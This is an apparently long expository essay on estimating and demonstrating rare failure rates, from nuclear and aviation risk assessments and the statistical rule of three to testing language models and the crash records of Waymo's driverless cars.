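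Engineers call this kind of improvement reliability growth. J. T. Duane described it in 1964, using records from aircraft and electrical power equipment. He found that if N failures have occurred in T hours of operation, the average failure rate so far tends to follow

N/T = K · T^(−α),

where K and α are constants for the equipment. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. If α is 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many hours bring the average rate down by a factor of ten. Each further improvement takes longer, because the faults that remain are the ones that rarely show themselves.

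In Duane's data, some equipment was 12 times as likely to fail at first as when it was mature. Benjamin and colleagues use the Shuttle to attribute a factor of two to better technology, and they attribute the remaining factor of six to surprises. For Army helicopters, missiles, radar and navigation systems, the same adjustment for better technology reduces the factor from six to three.

### A forecast for nuclear reactors

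By the early 1970s, American nuclear plants had run for years without a major accident, so there was no accident record to show how likely one was. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to reassure the public and asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the probability. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a review of Thomas Wellock's history of nuclear risk, puts the work at 60 person-years and the number of safety components in a plant at about 20,000.

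The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first full modern probabilistic risk assessment, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. This was far more cautious than an earlier calculation by General Electric. In 1966 the company put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year. It gave each of three main subsystems a 1 in 100 chance of failing and multiplied the three chances as if the failures were independent.

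In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam seal around some control cables. The fire spread, and indicator lights on the panel for the emergency cooling system began to brighten, dim and go out at random. No core melted. Rasmussen's method was designed to describe this sort of chain of small failures, but an analyst would have been unlikely to anticipate that a candle would start one. After a critical review in 1978, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it did not regard the estimates of overall risk in Rasmussen's study as reliable.

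Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents since then, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the forecast rate of 1 in 20,000. With only three accidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, and just includes the forecast. If the forecast was right, the expected number of accidents was 0.75, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. The record suggests that the study was too optimistic, but doesn't settle it.

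Benjamin and colleagues also suggest that the forecast was initially wrong by a factor of ten, because Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years. This is less convincing, since a period chosen to end soon after the second accident will make the accident rate look high. The comparison also includes Chernobyl, although Rasmussen was estimating the risk of American reactors.

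They add that only Fukushima came from a known type of risk. The other two involved poor control-room instruments and operator actions that the analysts hadn't modelled. One accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the forecast, so the study may have been fairly accurate about the dangers it covered. The classification is debatable, though, and moving Fukushima to the other group would leave no accidents from known risks.

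### Has the record refuted the industry's figures?

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or about one per 1,900. The eight include each of Fukushima's three melted reactors, a partial meltdown at Greifswald in East Germany, and two at Saint-Laurent in France, one of which melted 50 kilograms of fuel.

He compares this with the manufacturers' estimates for newer designs, not with the 1975 forecast. Areva gave about 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year for its EPR reactor and Westinghouse about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000, while Indian officials gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju starts by treating all accident rates as equally plausible and then updates on the record. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is below some very low value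 λ₀ is approximately

(λ₀T)^(n+1) / (n+1)!

For Kudankulam, λ₀T is about 0.0015 and n is 8, so the probability is about 1 in 10³¹. If we count Fukushima as one accident, the probability is still about 4 in 10²⁴.

These numbers are so extreme that the details of the count hardly matter. The argument is weaker when it comes to using old reactors to judge new ones. The record almost conclusively rules out an average core-damage rate of 1 in 10 million for the world's reactors, but the manufacturers hadn't claimed that average. Fukushima's damaged reactors dated from the 1970s, and a design with better backup cooling could be far safer.

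Raju anticipates this objection and repeats the calculation with an accident rate that falls as the industry gains experience. The probabilities remain tiny, but he limits the total improvement to a factor of 50. The observed rate is about 1,000 times Westinghouse's estimate, so this limit nearly rules out the estimate in advance. The calculation therefore gives someone who thinks a new design could be 1,000 times safer little reason to change their mind.

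They should still explain why they think so. The claimed improvement comes from the same kind of analysis that missed shared causes of failure at Fukushima, and no new design has run for close to a million years. Raju notes that suppliers refused to accept liability for accidents in India. If the Kudankulam figure were right, insuring one reactor for the full amount under Indian law should cost only about 2,500 rupees a year. The refusal is some evidence that suppliers doubt the figure, but a company may refuse even a very small chance of a claim that could ruin it, especially if it expects a future government to raise the limit.

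In the best-known defence of these assessments, researchers quoted by Raju accept much of his point. They say that the results are "not thought to represent the true risks" but give regulators and companies a useful basis for technical discussion. That is a good reason to do a PRA, but it does little to justify publishing the result to two decimal places.

Raju's clearest example comes from aviation. Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its new 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 70,000. The forecast and the record concern the same design and the same kind of failure, so two events are enough to reject the estimate. Boeing made many other estimates that never reached the news, but even the worst of a hundred accurate estimates would be very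 unlikely to miss by this much.

### Correcting a forecast

An obvious response to this record is to multiply new estimates by a correction factor. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) usually describes a mature rocket, after testing and early flights have removed many of its faults, so it tends to understate the risk of the first few launches.

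As a rough guide, Benjamin and colleagues would double the calculated risk for a new system with familiar technology, little time pressure and managers who put safety first. They would multiply it by about five for a system with new technology, a tight schedule and managers who care about cost at least as much as safety, and by up to ten for a project as rushed as the early Soyuz. They would add nothing once the same or an equivalent system has flown at least 125 times and its risk has clearly levelled off. These categories rest mainly on four launch programmes that differed in many ways, so nobody can separate the effects of management, haste and new technology.

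Engineers can be surprised even after a correction. NASA spent more than two years on the foam problem after Columbia, but on the next flight a one-pound piece came off a part of the tank that was not among the top expected risks. The Shuttle's manager, Wayne Hale, said "we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss", according to *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says* (2005).

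With any new technology, including AI, early failures will probably often come from causes that the designers missed or dismissed. A product that reuses a proven design should probably have fewer of these failures. Reuse may help less with language models, since retraining can change many behaviours at once, whereas Delta's engineers could replace one unreliable part and keep the rest.

The multipliers themselves are harder to apply to AI, because they only work as corrections to a competent calculation. Multiplying the Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 by five gives 1 in 20,000, which is still about 2,000 times too low. Similarly, if someone guesses that an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, without a record or a detailed analysis to support it, we have no reason to expect the guess to be wrong by a factor of five rather than 5,000, or even to be too low.

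## How much testing does it take to show that failures are rare?

Developers can test a system instead of guessing how often it will fail. Testing works well when failures are common, but a test of a very reliable system will usually end with no failures. That doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, so testers need a way to work out how high it could still be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program handles n independent test cases without a failure. If its true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit for p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

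(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 100, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces 3, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6.

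The same rule works for systems that run continuously, with hours in place of trials. Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) applies it to the targets of the IEC 61508 safety standard. To show at 95% confidence that a continuously running function fails less than once in 100 million hours, engineers need 300 million hours of operation without a failure, which would take one copy about 34,000 years.

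A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure probability is exactly 1 in 10,000, it will complete 30,000 trials without failing only 5% of the time. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 trials will fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. Testers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but they then need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. If they fix the fault instead, they have a new program and must start the trials again.

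### When the rule fails

The rule of three is valid only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, the inputs come from the operational profile and somebody notices every failure. Salako and Zhao (2022) describe the usual assumption of independent, identical trials as mathematically convenient, but it is easy to violate.

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that adds one to a counter every time it runs. The counter can't go above 65,535, so on run 65,536 it returns to zero and the program produces a wrong answer. A tester who sees 65,535 correct runs would calculate that the program fails less than once in about 22,000 runs, but the next run is certain to fail. The runs aren't independent, because the counter keeps its value from one run to the next. For a similar reason, running a million copies for an hour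 each adds up to a million hours of testing but gives little assurance about what one copy will do in its second hour.

Ladkin and Littlewood show that some programs with memory still meet the conditions. If a reactor's protection software returns to the same starting state after each use, testers can treat everything it receives during one use as a single input, but they have to check that nothing carries over to the next use.

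Matching the operational profile can be just as difficult. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when engineers put it into maintenance mode with a special combination of inputs. The records of past use will probably leave out these sessions, so a new customer who sometimes sends that combination by accident will see failures that couldn't be predicted from the records. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

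They conclude that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past inputs, not just a similar one. This is stricter than necessary for modest claims. If one input in 10,000 is of a new kind, and the program fails on all such inputs, its failure probability rises by only 1 in 10,000. That hardly matters for a claim of 1 in 100, but it makes a claim of 1 in a million false. Engineers therefore need to know more exactly how people will use the system when they want to show that failures are rarer.

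### Ten billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered how long it would take to test an aircraft control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

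Stopping at the first failure also makes for a poor test. If testers set it up to reject a good system only 5% of the time, it would accept a system with ten times the failure rate more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the chance of accepting the worse system to about 1%, but if the system is good, the third failure takes an average of 342 years to appear with 10,000 copies running. Testers could stop after about 93 years if they had seen fewer than three failures, because the system would already have passed. No manufacturer can wait even that long, and Butler and Finelli add that these systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

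The usual limit for airliners, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, is ten times looser. By the rule of three, showing that one system meets it would still take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies running continuously.

One possible shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. A system that runs once a second would then have about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

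In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed on an average of 0.07% of them. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. With independent failures, three voting versions would have been an improvement of nearly 500 times over a single version. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data by Les Hatton, who found an improvement of five to nine times. That is useful, but too small to get from a failure rate that engineers can confirm by testing to a known rate of one in a billion. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

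### Why fixing bugs doesn't shorten the test

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so the program improves. A software reliability growth model fits a curve to the times between failures and uses it to predict the failure rate after the latest fix. This is the software version of Duane's curve for aircraft and electrical equipment. In principle, the model means testers don't have to restart the count after every fix.

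Butler and Finelli fitted curves to failure data on six programs from an earlier NASA experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. On the fitted curve, each fix divided the failure probability by about four. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the aircraft requirement is equivalent to one failure in 360 trillion inputs. If the curve continued to hold, the program would reach that rate after 23 fixes.

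Testers can't fix the 23rd fault until they find it, and it would appear only about once in 107 trillion inputs. At ten inputs a second, running that many would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates generously assume that the curve, fitted to a handful of early faults, holds exactly for the later ones.

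Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and most of the models ignore this or assume it averages out.

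Growth models are still useful for modest reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can run several models on the same program's failures, see which predicted best and learn when to trust them. But the models can't add information beyond what was collected in the test.

### An exception for slow systems

Butler and Finelli found one case in which testing could support extremely low failure rates. The expected test time depends on how many inputs the system receives during a mission and how long each one takes to test. If testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, a system that rarely receives an input needs far less testing to meet the same mission requirement:

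| Inputs in real use | Expected test time to one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 16 months |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They didn't expect this to help much. Flight controls need at least about ten inputs a second, and testers can't change that rate. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, so each test takes longer. Testers also have to decide whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

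### What should a clean record make us believe?

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but someone deciding whether to use a system may prefer to know how likely it is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this probability with Bayesian statistics. This approach starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what an observer believes before the test, and updates it with the results.

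Suppose the observer knows very little and treats all failure rates λ as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the updated distribution for λ is t · e^(−λt). At a given rate, the chance of surviving another s hours is e^(−λs). Averaging over all the possible rates gives

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s).

If s equals t, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another million is about 1 in 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, testers would first need to see a billion hours without failure. Under the updated distribution, there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 3/t, which agrees with the rule of three.

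Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a program was made. So they asked what an observer would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to give the program an even chance of surviving a million hours once it had passed. In one of their examples, the observer must have already put that chance at 46%. The test raised it by only four percentage points, so almost all of the final confidence came from the prior.

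A developer's track record could justify a strong prior, but it usually supports only a limited one. If a method has produced n systems and all of them met the target, an observer who started with no opinion should give the next one a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting it. After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system falls short. This calculation also assumes that someone could tell that the first ten had met the target, which would take billions of hours of use for a one-in-a-billion target.

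### Assuming the worst about what the assessor hasn't said

Most experts can't describe a whole probability distribution for a failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses a single statement from them instead, such as "I am 99% confident that this system fails less than once in 2,000 demands." Many prior distributions fit this statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that makes failure on the next demand most likely.

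Before any testing, that prior puts 99% of the belief on a failure probability of exactly 1 in 2,000 and the other 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0105,

or about 1 in 95. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. This is why an expert who wants to treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure must be 99.91% confident in 1 in 10,000, if there are no tests to help.

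A few successful tests help a lot, because a system that always fails can't pass them. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case for the expert's 1% doubt is a system that fails about one time in 50, which is often enough to matter but still leaves a fair chance of passing all 50. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most 0.000573, or about 1 in 1,750. With a flat prior, the same 50 demands would only lower that chance to about 1 in 52. The difference comes from the expert's initial 99% confidence, so the lower figure is only as reliable as the reasons for that confidence.

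More testing can't bring the figure below 1 in 2,000, because the expert hasn't claimed that the system might be better than that. The figure can fall further if the expert also gives some probability to the program having no faults at all. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this easier to defend for a very simple program with some formal verification (mathematical proof that it meets its specification) than a claim that a complicated program has faults but almost never fails. An expert couldn't give a language model any chance of having no faults, because users already see it make mistakes.

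### The dispute over probabilities for design faults

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reported in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that, about 20 years after they submitted their earlier paper, engineers still disagreed about whether to use these probabilities at all. Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respect think nobody can estimate the probability of failure from design faults, so asking for an estimate wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves. Other engineers argue that because a failure rate of one in a billion can't be demonstrated, aviation should keep its existing approach of certifying software without a failure rate.

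Littlewood and Strigini still think that probability is the right way to describe safety. Engineers who argue that one set of development practices is safer than another are making a claim about how often accidents will happen, whether or not they give a number. If a calculation shows only weak grounds for believing that the chance of failure is one in a billion, Littlewood and Strigini see that as a benefit of the method.

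Sizewell B supports their view. Its main protection software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but Bishop and colleagues recount that the experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Later tests on realistic demands supported the looser figure. Showing 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, compared with 46,000 for the original requirement. If nobody had asked for a number, the plant's safety case might have relied on the software more than the evidence justified.

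Daniels and Tudor, by contrast, argue that most software violates the conditions behind the statistics, so a long record without failures creates too much confidence. They prefer formal verification, backed by testing where needed. They also note that in nearly 30 years under aviation's software standard, no airliner was lost in passenger service because software failed to meet its requirements. In several accidents, including those of the 737 MAX, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

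Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor's examples don't meet the conditions for using the model, so they can't show that it is flawed. This is a fair point about the mathematics, but Daniels and Tudor have reason to worry about practice. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves heard from assessors that quite a few developers want to "put in the numbers" from past use without checking the conditions. The two sides also agree more than their tone suggests, since Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple safety interlock with no memory.

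Daniels and Tudor's position is weak because their best evidence is itself a record of operation without failure. If aircraft with this software had flown a billion hours in total without such a loss, for example, the rule of three would put the average loss rate below three per billion hours. Anyone who uses the record to justify confidence in the next airliner has to assume that its software and use resemble those of earlier airliners. So probability seems hard to avoid, as Littlewood and Strigini argue, but Daniels and Tudor also seem right that a number based on unchecked assumptions can do harm.

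### When tests are cheap

A language model can answer a request in seconds, and its provider can run thousands of copies at once, which brings it close to Butler and Finelli's exception. Three million replies without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one reply in a million fails. If 10,000 copies each gave a reply every ten seconds, the test would take 50 minutes. Driverless cars have to be driven on real roads to produce the same kind of evidence.

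Ordinary software went through this change earlier. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) tested a control algorithm already in service, running 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, one core needs four hours to run the 4.6 million tests that, if none fail, would show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. Each core could run about a million cases a second without checking the answers, so nearly all the time was spent on checking.

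Testers call whatever makes this decision the test oracle. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once computing is cheap, doubts about the oracle and the test equipment limit what anyone can claim. Ashmore's oracle was a formal specification that a computer could run. No such specification exists for good medical advice. If a person needs two minutes to check each reply, checking three million takes 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work.

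A second language model can do the checking much faster, but it will miss some failures. If it catches a share s of them, a clean test of n replies shows only that

p < 3/(s · n).

If the judge misses half the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate only doubles. But a judge with the same weakness as the model it is checking may miss every failure of one kind, and then three million clean replies provide no evidence about that kind. False alarms are less of a problem. If the judge wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, people have to read 3,000 replies, which takes about 100 hours.

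Repeating prompts adds little information, because replies to the same prompt are not independent. Three million replies to 3,000 prompts might support an upper limit on the failure rate nearer 1 in 1,000 than 1 in a million.

The test prompts also have to resemble what users will ask, and some users will look for failures on purpose. The test would probably miss a fault that appears once in ten million ordinary requests, but someone who finds a prompt that triggers it can use that prompt every day. The rule of three doesn't account for this, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

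For AI agents, one trial is a whole task, which may take hours and change files or accounts. A hospital that wants to know how often an agent would wipe its records can't test this on the real system, so it needs a copy that behaves the same way. Short tasks are easier to test, but a million ten-minute tasks may reveal little about an agent that works for a week and keeps notes from one day to the next.

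Fast testing makes updates easier to handle. A provider can repeat a three-million-reply test in an hour after each change to the model, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can't repeat decades of flying after each change to a design. The provider needs new prompts each time, because if developers have already used the old ones to find and correct mistakes, the new model will probably do better on them than on users' requests.

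## What do the crash records of driverless cars show?

Driverless taxis are AI systems whose failures people already count in crashes per mile, a measure with a long record for human drivers. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, an Alphabet company that has run a public taxi service without human drivers since 2020. Its cars very probably have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar streets. The evidence about deaths is much weaker.

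### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their true rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

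At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe. Ten years later, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly the required distance. This doesn't refute their conclusion, because Waymo drove most of those miles while running a taxi service, after it had already decided by other means that the cars were ready.

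Waymo's miles also don't fully meet the rule's condition that the system and its use stay the same, because Waymo has changed its software and added cities several times. Strigini repeats this condition in a message that Derek Jones quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025).

### Crashes per million miles

Crashes without deaths are much more common than fatal ones, so estimating their rate takes far fewer miles. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published a comparison that has not yet been peer reviewed. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same four urban areas. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Their rate of such crashes per mile was 0.32 times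 the human rate, or 68% lower.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers. The latest paper covers 56.7 million miles, and Waymo's summary of it reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than for human drivers. The newer figures below run to June 2026. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in charts, so the last three intervals come from applying the standard calculation to its crash counts. This calculation assumes that the human rate is exact.

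| Source and miles | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | Injury crash | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo, 271 million | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Waymo, 271 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
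| Waymo, 271 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 at the human rate, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In these crashes, the other driver usually hits the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often, and the 40% difference could be due to chance.

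Insurance claims are a separate source of evidence. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims for Waymo's cars over 3.8 million miles with those for human drivers, and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A later study, also involving Waymo, covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Claims data can include crashes that nobody reported to the police, but they leave out crashes where nobody blamed the insured car.

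### Matching the human baseline

Researchers have to count the same kind of event to compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers fairly. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators to report crashes of automated vehicles, at first including almost any physical contact, but human drivers leave about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes unreported to the police. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for operators, bringing it closer to the usual rules for police reports.

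Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from 1,692 reports from all operators, leaving 977 incidents. They then excluded those on private property, those where a human was driving and those that weren't really crashes, such as a car touching a parking gate. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that 159 were, or might be, serious enough to report to the police. Waymo instead counts all reported injuries in its own crashes and raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes missing from the human data. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

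Both comparisons exclude freeways and count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's vehicle-based rate with a crash-based human rate would make Waymo's rate relative to human drivers look nearly twice as high as it is.

The choice of streets makes a bigger difference. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco baseline includes Oakland. Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there, because dense central districts have more crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from location, although the years and definitions also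 differ.

Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. With the lower baseline, corrected for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 64%. Waymo's weighting is reasonable because its taxis do work in the busiest districts, but the reduction would probably still be large without it.

### Objections to the comparison

Operators write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify these descriptions and checked the results against the coded fields in the same reports. The coded fields listed a police agency for 512 crashes, but the model classified 240 of those as not worth reporting to the police, nearly always because the description did not mention the police.

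Teoh and colleagues read the same kind of description, so they may also have missed some reportable crashes. They found that police were involved in 16% of the crashes they had excluded. If that share applies to the 308 driverless Waymo crashes among them, about 49 more should have been counted, and Waymo's rate would be 44% below the human rate instead of 68%. This adjustment probably adds too many crashes, because an officer at the scene doesn't always file a crash report. The airbag comparison avoids most of this problem because it hardly depends on judging how serious a crash was.

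Another objection is that driverless cars often travel empty, which lowers their injury count. About half of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved cars without passengers. Jang found that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of similar human crashes, and that empty cars explained about 42% of this gap. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes and injury crashes both fell by 82%, so empty cars can't explain most of the reduction in crashes, though they make the injury figures look somewhat better.

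The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo answers that it is measuring the effect of replacing the driving that happens now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both points seem right. A city can use the comparison to judge whether robotaxis are likely to reduce crashes there, but not whether they drive as well as a careful person would.

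### Too few miles for deaths

In the IIHS data, human drivers had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. This is twice the rate that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At the IIHS rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have included about one fatal crash, but operators reported none. A fleet with the same rate as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. The 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate is six per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

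Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have had roughly six fatal crashes. To show an improvement at 95% confidence, Waymo would need to have had at most one. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58 at the human rate. This is good evidence about serious injuries and deaths combined, but weaker evidence about deaths alone, because most of the 58 crashes would have caused serious injuries and no deaths.

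Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes it more likely that deaths will fall. But every simulated crash began with a human mistake, so the simulation can't measure how often the software will cause a fatal crash that a person would have avoided.

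### New streets and remote help

There is very little evidence about crash rates when driverless cars first enter a city. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% above the human rate, based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparison while it had few miles in either city. The cities in its current comparison get little snow, so the record is a poor guide to crash rates in a Chicago winter.

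Waymo's good crash record could not have predicted its problems on freeways, because its crash comparison covers only surface streets. In July 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars could drive at speed through freeway construction zones. It made changes and resumed freeway trips that summer. In November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways after three of them had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the United States. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

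The crash rate also reflects the work of remote staff. When a car encounters something unusual, it can request more information from a human agent. Waymo considers this help part of the design, and it was available on the miles counted. If Waymo gave each agent many more cars to look after, the existing record would be weaker evidence of the future crash rate.

### The same fault in every car

Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes at different times, Waymo's cars can all acquire the same fault from one software update. A release on 20 August 2025 introduced a fault in how they handled school buses, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could drive on while its red lights were still flashing. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.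 The tens of millions of miles driven before the release gave no information about this fault, because it did not yet exist.

Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November and said they now handled school buses better than human drivers. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Checking Waymo's comparison with human drivers would require knowing how many stopped school buses its cars met and how often human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses.

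These violations count as crashes only if a car hits something. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports, not crash reports, as the reason for opening the original investigation. A fleet could have an excellent crash rate while repeating a dangerous mistake that has not yet hurt anyone.

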